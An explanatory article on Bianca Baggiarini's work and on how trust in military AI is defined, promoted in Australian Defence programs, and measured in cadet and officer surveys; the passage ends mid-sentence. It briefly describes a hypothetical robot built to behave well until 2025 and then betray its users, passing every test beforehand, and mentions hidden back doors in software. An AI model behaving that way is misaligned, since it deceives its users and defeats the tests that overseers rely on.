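# Bianca Baggiarini on trust in military autonomous systems

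## What Baggiarini studies and what it means to trust a military machine

Bianca Baggiarini is a political sociologist at Deakin University in Australia. She studies the social, political and ethical effects of drones, military artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems, which are machines that can carry out some tasks, such as navigating or finding targets, without step-by-step human direction. Her stated interests include how people talk about trust when they debate these machines. Trust matters to armed forces because soldiers may leave a capable machine unused if they distrust it, or make mistakes by relying on a poor one. Scholars disagree about whether "trust" is the right word for what a soldier feels towards a machine, and about what officials gain by using the word.

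### Baggiarini's career and questions

Baggiarini studied political science and then sociology in Canada, finishing a doctorate at York University in Toronto in 2018. According to the Australian National University's profile, *Bianca Baggiarini*, she lectured from 2019 to 2022 at UNSW Canberra, the university campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy, and then joined ANU's Strategic and Defence Studies Centre. She moved to Deakin in 2025 as a lecturer in international relations. She has spent much of her career close to the military, the institution she studies. The Department of Defence funds a joint project on deterrence that she takes part in, and Erskine (2025), in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, lists her as a researcher on another Defence-funded project, about how AI may affect a state's decision to go to war.

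In her Deakin University profile, Bianca Baggiarini describes remote and autonomous systems as "an assemblage of sociotechnical practices and ideas". "Sociotechnical" usually describes something made up of people, institutions and machines whose effects nobody can neatly separate. An engineer studying a drone asks whether its sensors work, how often it fails and how to make it more reliable, while a political sociologist asks who gains authority from the drone, whose deaths it hides from view and which words make its use seem acceptable.

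For example, Baggiarini's doctoral thesis, *Drone Warfare and the Governing of Sacrifice* (2017), opens with an American raid on a village in Yemen in January 2017. The raid killed twenty-five civilians, nine of them children under thirteen, and one American, the Navy SEAL William Owens. Part of the failure was technical, as the drones apparently flew lower than usual that night and alerted the villagers, but Baggiarini spends more time on what officials said afterwards. White House spokespeople spoke of Owens's "ultimate sacrifice", and the press secretary said that anyone who questioned the raid's success did Owens's life a disservice. Owens's father called the mission stupid and refused to meet the president. Baggiarini argues that talk of sacrifice depoliticised the raid, because once Americans owed Owens an eternal debt, both his death and the deaths of the Yemenis seemed justified.

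Trust is another warm word that officials attach to weapons, and she might treat it the same way. Her Australian National University profile states that she is examining "the role of trust discourse in shaping debates about military AI". Trust discourse is the language about trust used in documents and by officials and researchers, including what it emphasizes or leaves out. The profile's description is the most direct public statement of her interest. She appears to have published no article, chapter, talk or interview devoted to trust itself. Her newer Deakin profile does not mention the subject, and the projects she describes there concern deterrence and the memory of wars fought at a distance.

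Readers have to infer her view from related work. The closest in subject is a chapter on a survey of officer cadets, *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* (Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka, 2025). She also discusses algorithmic war in a 2024 article in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* and in a 2024 BISA conference talk, *Through a Glass, Darkly*, where she questions whether greater transparency is the remedy many take it to be. Her book *Governing Military Sacrifice* came out in 2026. A less closely related article, written with Natalia Jevglevskaja, covers AI and military recruitment and appeared in the Australian Department of Defence's *Australian Journal of Defence and Strategic Studies* (2021). Other writers supply the definitions of trust and the main critiques of the word in AI policy.

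### Trust as confidence in performance

Trust is a willingness to depend on another party or thing when it could fail and its conduct cannot be fully checked. Bareis (2024) points out in *The trustification of AI* that users with perfect knowledge of a technology and perfect control over it would not need to trust it. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make a person, institution or machine deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Bareis cites a standard three-place formula, "B is trustworthy for person A with regard to the performance of x". For example, a mine-clearing robot might deserve an engineer's trust on a gravel road but not in deep mud.

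Reliance is acting on a system's output or behavior. People often rely on a system because they trust it, but they also rely on things they distrust when they have no alternative. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs.

Engineers and defence researchers mostly work with a narrower idea of trust. In *Trusted Partners*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) define trust as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can accomplish the tasks set for it. Their definition is broad enough to cover a robot vehicle, a virtual assistant and software that recommends decisions without the user noticing it. They warn that too little trust leads soldiers to neglect capable equipment, and too much leads them to rely on limited or untested equipment. Marijan, in *Trust by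 Design?*, also calls a calibrated level of trust essential in military uses of AI.

On this account, designers can do a lot to establish trust before a soldier encounters the machine. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a supply convoy in which soldiers drive some of the trucks and the other trucks drive themselves. A soldier in the convoy needs to know what a driverless truck will do if it meets an obstacle. The developers therefore include that need in the original requirements, build a function that lets the soldier ask the system "what if" questions and get answers in ordinary language, and test the function before anyone certifies the truck. Defence researchers call this building trust into the system. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, likewise stress that autonomous weapons need to be reliable and transparent.

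The phrase is a little misleading, as Konaev and colleagues recognise. They quote a 2017 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation: "trust is not an innate trait of the system". Designers can make a truck more predictable, but whether a driver trusts it also depends on the driver's temperament, past experience and situation, and on the unit's culture. Konaev and colleagues found that few American military research programs on autonomy or AI directly studied trust between people and machines. Most worked on features that ought to encourage it, such as explainability and robustness.

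Part of the reason is that trust is hard to measure. Some researchers record brain activity or facial expressions, some watch whether people follow a machine's advice, and others use questionnaires. The results do not always agree. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, against 25 percent of Americans. They also cite earlier research on attitudes to robots in which the American participants were the most positive. The two studies asked about different things, and a figure for "trust" means little unless the reader knows what the researchers asked and about which machine.

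### What calibration captures and what it misses

An invented example illustrates calibration. Suppose a detector raises 100 alerts for enemy vehicles, and 90 are correct. One operator, Ben, accepts the 90 correct alerts and rejects the 10 false ones, so his trust matches the detector's actual performance on each alert. Another operator, Ana, accepts all 100 and therefore acts on ten reports of enemy vehicles that were not there. If she does so because she believes the detector never errs, she trusts it too much.

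Ben does better than Ana because he has some way of telling good alerts from bad, perhaps a second sensor or long experience of what causes the detector to make mistakes. Matching his acceptance rate to the detector's 90 percent accuracy would not be enough. An operator who rejected ten of the 100 alerts at random would have the same rate, but on average would accept 81 correct alerts and 9 false ones, and reject 9 correct alerts and 1 false one. That makes 82 right decisions, fewer than Ana's 90. Engineers care so much about explanations and test results because they give operators a basis for calibrating their trust.

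Ana may also be better calibrated than she looks. Suppose she knows that one alert in ten is false but cannot tell which. Accepting every alert is sensible as long as acting on a false one does less than nine times the harm of ignoring a correct one. That may well be true if accepting an alert means sending a patrol to look, but it may not be if it means firing a missile. The same 100 acceptances could therefore come from blind faith or from carefully weighing the harms, and we could not tell which from a record of her decisions.

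The difficulty grows when the operators are under orders. Suppose two units each accept 90 of 100 alerts from identical detectors. Soldiers in the northern unit have used theirs for months and think it dependable. Soldiers in the southern unit think theirs is useless, but their commander has ordered them to act on every alert that a second sensor does not contradict. The logs are identical, so a researcher who measured trust by compliance would give both units the same score, even though the southern soldiers rely on their detector without trusting it. If the commander withdrew the order, they would probably stop using it immediately.

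A well-made questionnaire would reveal this difference, so the difference does not refute the engineering account. But the questionnaire would not show why the southern commander gave the order, whether the soldiers could have objected, or who would answer for a wrong strike. Those questions concern the army more than the detector, and improving the detector would not resolve them.

### Trust as a relation and as a way of talking

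Some philosophers would say that even the northern soldiers do not trust their detector. Bareis reviews a line of argument in which trust involves an expectation of goodwill, so that a person whose trust is misplaced feels betrayed and not merely let down. On this view, only things with wills can be trusted, and a detector has no will. The philosopher Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that "my old car is reliable rather than trustworthy". This view conflicts with the broad definition of trust, which allows people to trust things as well as one another and fits how soldiers and officials speak. Jones's objection is still a useful reason to ask whether a person who claims to trust a weapon in fact trusts the people who built it, tested it and ordered its use.

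Sociologists have long studied trust of that kind, which they call "system trust". It is the confidence people place in large arrangements of strangers, such as banks or hospitals, whose workings they cannot inspect. In *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, Barrett-Taylor and Byrne apply a similar idea to defence. They argue that military AI is a socio-technical object that depends on relations between its components, rather than a single actor, so commanders and logisticians may have to reconsider what it means to trust it. Bareis, who writes mainly about civilian AI, also holds that trust in a machine extends to the programmers and companies behind it, the regulators who oversee it and the stories people tell about it.

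Bareis examined the European Union's rules on "trustworthy AI" and found that they don't define trust. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, which in some cases the provider carries out itself, and the Act's drafters treat a pass as a mark of trustworthiness. Bareis calls this reasoning slightly circular, since it treats AI as trustworthy because the EU has regulated it. He also defends distrust, which policy papers tend to treat as a drawback. Citizens who distrust a system may be the ones who notice that it works badly.

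Krüger and Wilson (2022) take the criticism further in *The problem with trust*. They read more than 100 publications on AI and society, mostly journal articles and government strategies, using critical discourse analysis, a method that looks for power relations in the way people write. They concluded that authors increasingly treat trust as a commodity. Machine learning needs huge amounts of data, which come from people who use AI services, and people use services they trust. In this view, trust is a raw material that governments and companies must extract from the public, much like the data. The World Economic Forum, for example, wrote in a report that public comfort with AI "may already be moot", yet urged continued work on building trust. Treating trust this way leaves out the question of whether the systems deserve it.

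Krüger and Wilson concede that their sample is selective, so they have identified a pattern but not shown how common it is. Their explanation also fits armies imperfectly, because an army can order its soldiers to use a machine, as the southern unit's commander did, while a company must win over its customers. But an army still needs consent from other people, including the voters and legislators who pay for the machine and the allies who fight beside it, and in those cases the resemblance to civilian policy is closer.

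Sian Troath's *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) is the closest work to the study of military trust discourse described in Baggiarini's profile. Troath read American, British and Australian defence documents and identified a "politics of trust" in them. The documents discuss at length how to make autonomous systems ethical and trustworthy, but cover in much less detail whom governments will use them against and why. They also tend to present trust as a national virtue. In 2017 a US Navy advisory committee wrote that adversaries were "almost certainly willing to tolerate less trust" in new autonomous systems than Americans were. British officials wrote that they must be ethical in developing AI and also "be seen to be ethical".

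The argument resembles Baggiarini's account of sacrifice after the Yemen raid. In both, the use of an admirable word cuts off debate about violence. The evidence is limited because Troath concentrated on documents that use the language of trust. These are a fair guide to how the word is used, but a poor guide to how important it is in defence planning as a whole. Troath also leaves for later research whether such language changes what armed forces do and whether its audiences believe it.

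## How Australian defence programs made trust a goal

In *Trusting technology to wage war*, Troath found an especially strong emphasis on trust in Australia. The government launched the Trusted Autonomous Systems research centre in 2018 to bring Defence, industry and universities together. The book *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* came out the same year. In 2020 some of the same people published a method for making military AI ethical, with trust as one of its five parts.

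### How the word entered the programs

In *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018) collected chapters on subjects from robot swarms to economics. Hussein Abbass worked at the University of New South Wales, and the other two editors worked for the Defence Science and Technology Group, the Department of Defence's research arm. All three doubted that researchers would ever agree on one definition of trust. They also objected to the usual approach of working out how people trust each other and then applying the answer to machines. In their view, trust between a person and a fully autonomous machine must be mutual, because the machine must also judge whether to depend on the person.

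In one chapter, Benjamin Johnson and colleagues consider when a machine should refuse a human's goal, for instance because pursuing it would be illegal. In another, Selmer Bringsjord and a co-author prove that, under certain formal assumptions, a machine that is both autonomous and creative will tend to be untrustworthy from the standpoint of a fully informed, rational observer. This implies that engineers should build in protections and that societies will need legal and ethical limits on such machines, as they do on people.

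The centre had a more practical purpose. The Australian Department of Defence said it needed "highly trusted, robust and resilient" systems that could work outside controlled environments and cope with the scale and uncertainty of military operations. "Trusted" here means something close to dependable, but anyone who calls a system trusted before soldiers have used it also assumes that they will come to trust it.

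The government committed A$50 million over seven years to the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *First Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems formed*. The founding members were Defence, RMIT University and two arms companies, BAE Systems Australia and DefendTex. The first chair, Jim McDowell, had been chief executive of BAE Systems. The centre formally launched at a robotics conference in Brisbane in May 2018 (ADBR 2018). Its stated aim is to make Australian industry more competitive, productive and sustainable, so its work on trust also had a commercial purpose.

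The centre's present status is not publicly clear, including whether Defence extended its term. The Australian Department of Defence's guide to the program, *DST Defence CRC*, sets a term of five to seven years for each centre of this kind, with one possible extension of up to three years. The first term should therefore have ended by about 2025, and an extension could run until about 2028. In Defence Connect's *TAS an Australian leader in trusted uncrewed and autonomous systems*, chief executive Glen Schafer said that six years of work had produced significant new military capability. The Queensland Government's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)*, an undated directory entry, lists the renamed organisation as having between 20 and 100 research staff.

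### Turning trust into a checklist

Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, tried to turn trust into tasks for a project team. Their report resulted from a three-day workshop that the air force, Defence scientists and the centre ran in Canberra in 2019 for 104 people from 45 organisations. Kate Devitt, the lead author, worked for both the Defence Science and Technology Group and the centre. The report does not represent an official Defence position.

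Participants posted claims about ethical AI on a website, attached evidence for or against them, and voted on them. Only 56 people used the site, posting 84 claims. The organisers kept a claim if more than 80 percent of voters agreed with it, at least twelve people had contributed, and the supporting evidence clearly outweighed the opposing evidence. They then consulted Defence officials and sorted the remaining topics into five "facets".

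This procedure favours claims that few people dispute. Suppose a participant had written that Australia should never send autonomous weapons to a war that Parliament has not approved. However important the claim was, it might well have been dropped because participants disagreed about it. The filter probably made political questions less likely to be kept, though the organisers did not set out to exclude them.

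The first facet, responsibility, covers who answers for a system's actions. Devitt and colleagues worry about "moral crumple zones", in which an operator takes the blame when a much larger system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Governance concerns how people control the system. If software reports 65 percent confidence in its advice, for example, a commander needs to know what the number means. In discussing law, participants suggested that AI might recognise red crosses and signs of surrender, although enemies could fake them. Traceability requires records that let investigators "rewind" a decision after it goes wrong.

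The report divides the remaining facet, trust, into seven topics. Two are whether Australia depends on foreign suppliers and whether someone in the supply chain could have hidden a back door in the software. The others are safety, testing, misuse by enemies, help for people making ethical decisions under pressure, and the treatment of Defence personnel's data.

One of the report's cases, from 1988, illustrates how a team might apply these ideas. The crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. The ship's computer showed a civilian signal, but several crew members remembered identifying a fighter, and some reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. The captain believed that Iran was mounting a coordinated attack. Devitt and colleagues suggest that software might have shown him the contrary evidence in time.

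Suppose a team wants to build that software. Following the report's checklist, it first describes the military setting, here the defence of a ship in crowded waters, and the decisions the software will support. It then explains how the software will fit in with the crew. A captain with two minutes to decide cannot read five scenarios, so the display must be simple. The team must also plan for misuse, such as an enemy fighter that broadcasts a civilian signal. Finally, it names the ethical framework it will use, brings in specialists and chooses its tests.

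Next the team fills in a risk matrix. One entry might be a trial in which the software receives contradictory signals. The team records that this trial belongs to the trust facet under "test and evaluation", estimates the risk of leaving it out, and lists the actions, timetable, expected result, person responsible and progress. If a larger project passes a certain level of ethical risk, the contractor also writes a full legal and ethical plan, which Defence can use when it reviews whether a weapon is lawful.

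The matrix is useful because it puts somebody's name next to each risk. But the team estimates the risk to "the project objectives". The method covers airline passengers through the law on protecting civilians, and the matrix does not require a separate estimate of the danger to them. Devitt and colleagues also admit that tests offer limited guarantees for a system that keeps adapting, especially in unforeseen situations.

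### Whose trust, and for what purpose

Troath distinguishes three groups whose trust armed forces want. Personnel have to be willing to use the machines. The public has to grant a social licence, the acceptance that lets an institution carry on an activity. Allies need to be confident that Australia will use the machines responsibly and in line with their expectations. One group may trust a system while another does not. For example, a gunner may trust a missile-defence system that has stopped every rocket so far, while voters oppose the war it is used in. Better engineering would greatly strengthen the gunner's trust, but it would do very little to change the voters' view of the war.

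The Australian documents often treat trust as a settled part of the future. The navy wrote that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities". The army drew a progression that begins with a few robotic additions to existing equipment and ends with "Trusted Autonomy" replacing that equipment. In these documents, AI must also be ethical to be trustworthy, and vice versa, which makes it hard to say what either word adds.

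Troath also finds a flattering picture of Australia in this language. Defence planners wrote that authoritarian regimes would approach trust differently from democracies. Devitt said in an interview that "no one wants to be the baddies" and that Australia should be "a strong, powerful, terrifying goodie". Troath builds on the scholar Maja Zehfuss, who argued that talk of ethics has helped to legitimise war and even made it more violent. If officials have cast their side as the good one, it can seem less urgent to ask whom it will attack and why.

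Troath objects to how little the documents include about the war in which a weapon is used, because a weapon's reliability doesn't show whether the war is just. For example, an armed drone could identify vehicles correctly 99 times in 100, with operators who know when to doubt it and tests approved by allied officers, in either a just war or an unjust one.

A defender of the programs could reply that ministers, not engineers, choose Australia's wars, and that a manual on testing sensors is a strange place to debate those choices. This is a fair defence of the manual, but it works less well for documents in which officials seek the public's trust. Citizens deciding whether to trust Defence with armed drones have good reason to ask where Defence will send them.

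Baggiarini has not published this argument about trust, but she shares its starting point, that autonomous systems are sociotechnical. On that view, a drone program includes ministers, contractors and official language as well as aircraft, so testing the aircraft would not settle whether the program deserves trust. Holding this view does not commit her to Troath's further claim that the language of trust hides the politics of war, although her work on sacrifice makes it plausible that she accepts it.

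### Did the programs treat trust as engineering?

The programs' writers had a broader view of trust than their critics might suggest. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, a chapter of *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for trust. She borrows a model from management research that divides trustworthiness into competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). Between people, a single lapse of integrity can destroy trust in a way that a single blunder does not. People seem less forgiving when machines blunder. The first fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot caused widespread doubt about the technology, even though human drivers regularly make deadly mistakes.

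Machines have no motives, so Devitt suggests that integrity may matter mainly in the people who design and sell them. No one person can vouch for every part of a complex drone, so users have to depend on regulators, manufacturers and operating crews, who must deserve trust themselves. She also imagines a robot programmed to behave well until 2025 and then betray its users. Users have good reason to ask who built a robot, because one like this would pass every test before that date.

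Devitt proposes that trust rises with a machine's competence until the machine is about as good as a person, then falls as its decisions become too hard to understand. She says this needs testing. Her example is an AI commander that orders a platoon to a place that makes no sense to the soldiers and seems to put lives at needless risk. She thinks the soldiers should not trust it, even if it makes better decisions than a human would. This conflicts with the idea of calibrated trust, under which they should trust the better commander more. Her reason is partly legal, since soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders, which is hard to do when they cannot tell what an order is for.

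Assaad's *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains* summarises a workshop that the Australian National University and Defence scientists held in June 2024. She calls trust a socio-technical problem and ties it to social licence, which a single accident could destroy. She writes that purely technical approaches will miss the "foundational human element of trust". Yet, like the engineers, she uses a working definition of trust as "confidence in the reliability of a system" in its intended use.

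Assaad recommends agreeing on vocabulary, designing systems with the people they affect, and better educating the public about what the machines can and cannot do. Education would help someone who fears a surveillance drone because she believes it can read minds, but not someone who understands the drone and objects to the government using it to watch a protest. An official who treats that objection as a mistake about the technology will misunderstand it.

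Australians seem to separate a technology from its users. Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, cite a 2020 survey of more than 2,500 people that found low trust in AI systems generally. Respondents trusted research institutions and Defence organisations most to use AI, and companies least. Defence may therefore risk losing more goodwill than it could gain.

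Officials have also given space to harder questions. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic introduce a special issue of the *Australian Army Journal* by asking what an AI arms race would permit Australia to do. They also ask who should bear the consequences, and observe that in war it is too often the innocent.

The ideas behind these programs therefore went beyond engineering. Devitt had written about integrity, institutions and unlawful orders before the centre had done much work. The charge that the programs took a purely engineering view of trust is more accurate about their tools, which presented trust to project teams as a set of topics such as supply chains and testing, with reliability at its core. Troath's narrower complaint, that the programs said little about the purposes of war, is better supported.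 The journal issue is an exception, but it is scholarly debate that no project team has to act on.

### Baggiarini's ties to Defence

Baggiarini has worked in some of the same institutions. She held a post at UNSW Canberra on the ethics of military AI, and Defence has funded two of her projects, one on decisions to go to war (2022 to 2025) and one on deterrence (2024 to 2027). These links do not show that the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre funded her work.

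Funding can influence a scholar without anyone asking her to change a conclusion. Defence has more reason to pay for a study of whether soldiers will use a new robot than for one on whether Australia should have joined a particular war. A researcher who hopes for another grant may also soften her wording. Troath had more distance from Defence because New Zealand's Marsden Fund, which supports basic research, funded the article.

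But a grant does not show that a critic has softened her views, let alone that her arguments are wrong. A contract that let Defence block publication, or a clear difference between her funded and unfunded work, would be better evidence. Baggiarini questioned the value of transparency in 2024, while both projects were under way. This is only slight evidence of her independence, because a defence department may not mind hearing that transparency has limits. Her ties also gave her access to officers and officials, which a scholar of military institutions needs.

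### The policy of March 2026

In November 2021, Devitt and Copeland wrote that Australia had no AI governance framework specifically for Defence. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) now fills that gap. The policy covers AI from research to decommissioning, in offices as well as in weapons. It commits Defence to obeying the law, following five principles and matching its controls to the risk. The principles are that people remain accountable, that they consider the effects on humans, that systems are explainable, that systems are reliable and secure, and that systems are designed to limit unintended bias and harm.

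The most concrete rules concern accountability. Every AI system must have an Accountable Officer, a named official who answers for it at its current stage. When a system moves from purchase into service, the outgoing officer must document its risks, limits and controls and explain them to the incoming officer. Officials can never transfer accountability to the machine, and each remains answerable for their own contribution.

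If a detector like the southern unit's led to a wrong strike, investigators would know to ask its Accountable Officer about it, but that officer might be a capability manager in Canberra. The commander who ordered soldiers to obey the detector's alerts would answer separately for that order. Defence does not explain in the policy how soldiers could object to such an order.

Defence requires "robust Test and Evaluation", reviews after incidents and controls at every stage. Staff who work on AI for a weapon must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether it needs a review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check that new weapons are lawful. The policy sets no pass marks, does not require anyone outside Defence to run the tests and includes no promise to publish the results. A project team would still need something like the 2020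 method to turn the policy into practical steps.

Trust was one of the five facets in 2020, but it is not one of the five principles. Defence does call public trust critical to getting the benefits of AI and lists "trusted autonomy" among the things it hopes AI will make possible. Leaving trust out of the principles is arguably an improvement. Defence cannot order the public to trust a system the way it can order an officer to sign for the system's known faults, and a rule that demanded trust would encourage officials to focus on making systems look trustworthy. The drawback is that no officer has the job of finding out whether the public trusts these systems or why some people do not.

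The policy also leaves decisions about the purposes of war to others. Defence answers to the government, and the policy lists the parliamentary committees and auditors who can examine Defence's work. Those bodies may soon have more to examine, because in August 2026 the government launched a ten-year defence innovation strategy with AI as one of six priorities, according to Cyber Daily's *Artificial intelligence a key area of Australia's 2026 Defence Innovation* (2026).

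## How future officers' attitudes to autonomous systems were measured

Troath left open whether the audiences for official talk about trust believe it. Young officers are one such audience, since they will lead the units that use the machines. In early 2019, researchers at UNSW Canberra surveyed more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen (trainee naval officers) at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Galliott and Wyatt (2020) published the main figures in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Galliott and colleagues, including Baggiarini, appear to interpret the same survey in their chapter, since both publications describe an unusually large survey of cadets at the academy and Jai Galliott is the first author of both.

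### Four robots

Nearly all the cadets were between 18 and 24, and about a quarter were women. Forty-five percent of the cadets were from the army, 33 percent from the air force and 22 percent from the navy. Galliott and Wyatt give no response rate, so readers cannot judge whether cadets with strong views were more likely to take part.

The researchers asked whether cadets would be willing to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". They described four potentially lethal robots, each more independent than the last. The table below gives shortened versions of the descriptions in Galliott and Wyatt (2021), *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes*.

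| What the robot can do | How the cadets answered |
|---|---|
| Nothing without a human operator, who controls every function | 3.3% unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
| Some preprogrammed functions by itself, under human control | 6.0% unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
| Decide how to use force in set areas, as programmed, without direct human oversight | 51.7% willing or somewhat willing |
| Set and complete its own tasks anywhere, without human input, and learn from its mistakes | 41.9% (navy), 48.2% (army) and 50% (air force) unwilling or somewhat unwilling |

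Galliott and Wyatt conclude that "a significant majority would be unwilling" to serve beside the fourth robot, but the unwilling share in their own figures appears to be about 47 percent when weighted by the size of each service. They may have counted unsure cadets as unwilling. In a note on the third robot, they write that 189 of 365 army cadets "expressed discomfort", a total that includes the 16 percent who were unsure. Government Executive (2020), an American news outlet, repeated the majority claim and described the cadets as frontline personnel who were "more apprehensive than their commanders". The cadets were still in training, and the researchers had not surveyed any commanders.

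The fourth robot also differs from the third in several ways, so a cadet's answer would not show which feature she objected to. She might accept a robot that chose its own route through a minefield but refuse one whose behaviour could change after testing.

Even when a human controlled every function, 27 of about 800 cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. Galliott and Wyatt think the wording had an effect, because the descriptions of the first two robots could fit equipment that Australian forces already use. If they are right, the word "robot" itself makes some future officers wary, which is relevant to the study of trust discourse. But 27 is few enough that careless answers could account for some of them.

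### What mattered to the cadets

The researchers also asked the cadets how much ten possible benefits and thirteen possible risks mattered to their views. Between 83 and 89 percent rated protecting Australian personnel, allies and civilians as important. Fewer than 12 percent gave much weight to reducing harm to enemy combatants, which Galliott and Wyatt call a warning sign and a reason for more ethics training. Lower costs, which defence planners often cite in favour of these machines, were important to only 26.5 percent.

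More than 86 percent of cadets rated targeting accuracy as an important risk, compared with 83 percent for safety, 75.5 percent for the loss of human control and only 59.4 percent for accountability. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that cadets worried more about a machine acting outside human control than about who would be held responsible. Alternatively, cadets may have assumed that the chain of command would determine who was to blame.

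In a separate question, cadets ranked who should be responsible when a robot like the third one makes an error while following the manufacturer's instructions. The ranking ran from "most responsible" to "somewhat responsible", so cadets had no clear way to say that somebody bore no responsibility.

In a related article on design, Galliott and Wyatt found that ease of use would be less of a barrier to "trusted deployment" than doubts about how a system makes decisions and whether its operator can monitor it. They asked about features such as a way to learn who had authorised a robot's actions, a way to check that it had understood a command and a measure of its confidence in its decisions. Such features would help an officer judge how much to trust the robot. They would also help investigators after a mistake, so an officer might want them even if she did not trust the robot.

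### Soldiering as a calling or a job

Galliott and colleagues conclude that cadets are open to working with autonomous systems under the right conditions. This fits the figures, since nearly all the cadets would serve with a robot under human control and far fewer would serve with one that used force on its own. The chapter also connects these attitudes with changes in military work, its rewards and what it means to be a soldier.

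The American sociologist Charles Moskos set out the two models of service behind this argument in the 1970s. In the institutional model, service is a calling, and soldiers accept danger and hardship out of duty. The institution gives them honour, housing and a way of life in return. The occupational model treats service as a job that people take for the pay and leave if they get a better offer. Galliott and colleagues argue that armed forces have shifted towards the occupational model as they try to make use of cadets who are comfortable with technology.

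They connect the shift to "neoliberal governing", which usually means running public institutions on market principles and treating citizens as people who invest in themselves. An army governed this way might advertise drone training as a route to a well-paid civilian career. Galliott and colleagues caution against applying market ideas of freedom to the military. A lieutenant who dislikes her platoon's new robot cannot leave in the middle of a battle the way a software engineer can resign over a product she dislikes.

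One published figure does not fit this argument well. Only 33.6 percent of cadets rated new jobs and skills as an important benefit of autonomous systems, far fewer than chose protecting comrades and civilians. Cadets who saw the military mainly as a career might have rated skills higher. But this is weak evidence, because the question was about the benefits of robots, not the cadets' reasons for enlisting.

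Galliott and colleagues also consider whether cadets would rather oversee a robot or carry out a mission themselves. This preference alone is weak evidence of how much they trust the robot. One cadet may choose to oversee it because she thinks it will do the job well, and another because he doubts it and wants someone watching. A third may trust the robot completely but want to go himself because he thinks soldiers ought to share the danger. That last reason relates to Baggiarini's work on sacrifice.

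The chapter ends with a warning about "unchecked technological fetishism" and the risk of moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to make moral judgements because they lack practice. Vallor (2013) had raised the same concern in *The Future of Military Virtue*. For example, a lieutenant who spends months at a checkpoint deciding whether approaching cars are a threat gradually learns when to hold fire by making mistakes and listening to her sergeant. If software sorts the cars for her, she gets much less practice and may judge badly when the software fails. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu (2026) expects autonomous weapons to make soldiers slacken in this way, and argues that military ethics would then decay because soldiers normally acquire its virtues by repetition on the job.

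*Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, takes the concern about moral deskilling seriously but questions whether "deskilling" is the right concept for analysing it, partly because the debate confuses warriors with soldiers. The cadet survey cannot settle whether deskilling occurs, since cadets have not yet had the practice they might lose. More cadets rated the effect on service values as unimportant than rated any other risk that way. This may show that they had not thought about the problem, but not that their judgement had declined. A better test would follow officers for several years, some with the software and some without, and compare their decisions in exercises where the software fails.

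### From willingness to trust

Galliott and Wyatt treat willingness as closely tied to trust. They argue that if the lieutenant commanding a rifle platoon is unwilling to deploy with an armed robot, her soldiers are unlikely to trust it and may leave it behind. That is plausible, but willingness to deploy with a robot doesn't always show trust in it. Suppose one cadet, Priya, thinks the fourth robot would identify targets better than she could, but is unwilling to deploy with it because she believes no machine should decide to kill. Another cadet, Tom, thinks the robot is unreliable but would go because he expects to follow orders. The researchers would count Priya as unwilling and Tom as willing, but it would be a mistake to infer that she distrusts the robot's performance or that he trusts it.

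Galliott and Wyatt concede that the cadets were young and inexperienced, and that results from Australia may not apply elsewhere. They recommend interviewing some of the same cadets to learn the reasons for their answers. They pay less attention to the gap between what people say and what they do. The answers may overstate refusal, because a cadet can tick "unwilling" without consequence, while an officer who refuses to deploy may lose her career. The answers could also overstate acceptance, if cadets who like the idea of a robot teammate switch it off the first time it points a gun at a civilian.

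The Department of Defence funded at least part of this research, and Galliott and Wyatt recommend adding trust exercises to the academy's curriculum, along with training to "dispel remaining myths". But some of the cadets' worries are not myths. A cadet who fears a robot that learns in the field, for example, shares Devitt and colleagues' doubts about testing such systems. Defence funding may encourage readers to treat unwillingness as a fault in the cadets, while Galliott and colleagues' warning about technological fetishism discourages that reading.

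### An experiment with American officers

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, asked about trust directly in an October 2023 experiment with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Nearly 100 gave usable answers. They were not a representative sample, but the military will draw its future generals and admirals from officers like them. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko writes that earlier studies of Australian soldiers did not specifically address the trust needed for people and machines to work together.

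Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a conjoint design, a method common in market research. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war, and rated each from "strong distrust" to "strong trust". A computer randomly set nine features in every description:

- whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space
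- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- its autonomy
- the number of civilians killed
- the number of American soldiers saved
- its contribution to the mission
- who regulated it
- which other country had adopted it

Because the computer set each feature independently, the other eight balance out on average. Lushenko could therefore compare the ratings of all the fully autonomous systems with those of all the systems that shared control with a human. He converted the five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which one step, such as from neutral to mild trust, equals 0.25. Systems with shared control averaged 0.68 and fully autonomous ones 0.59, so full autonomy cost about a third of a step. These were his main results:

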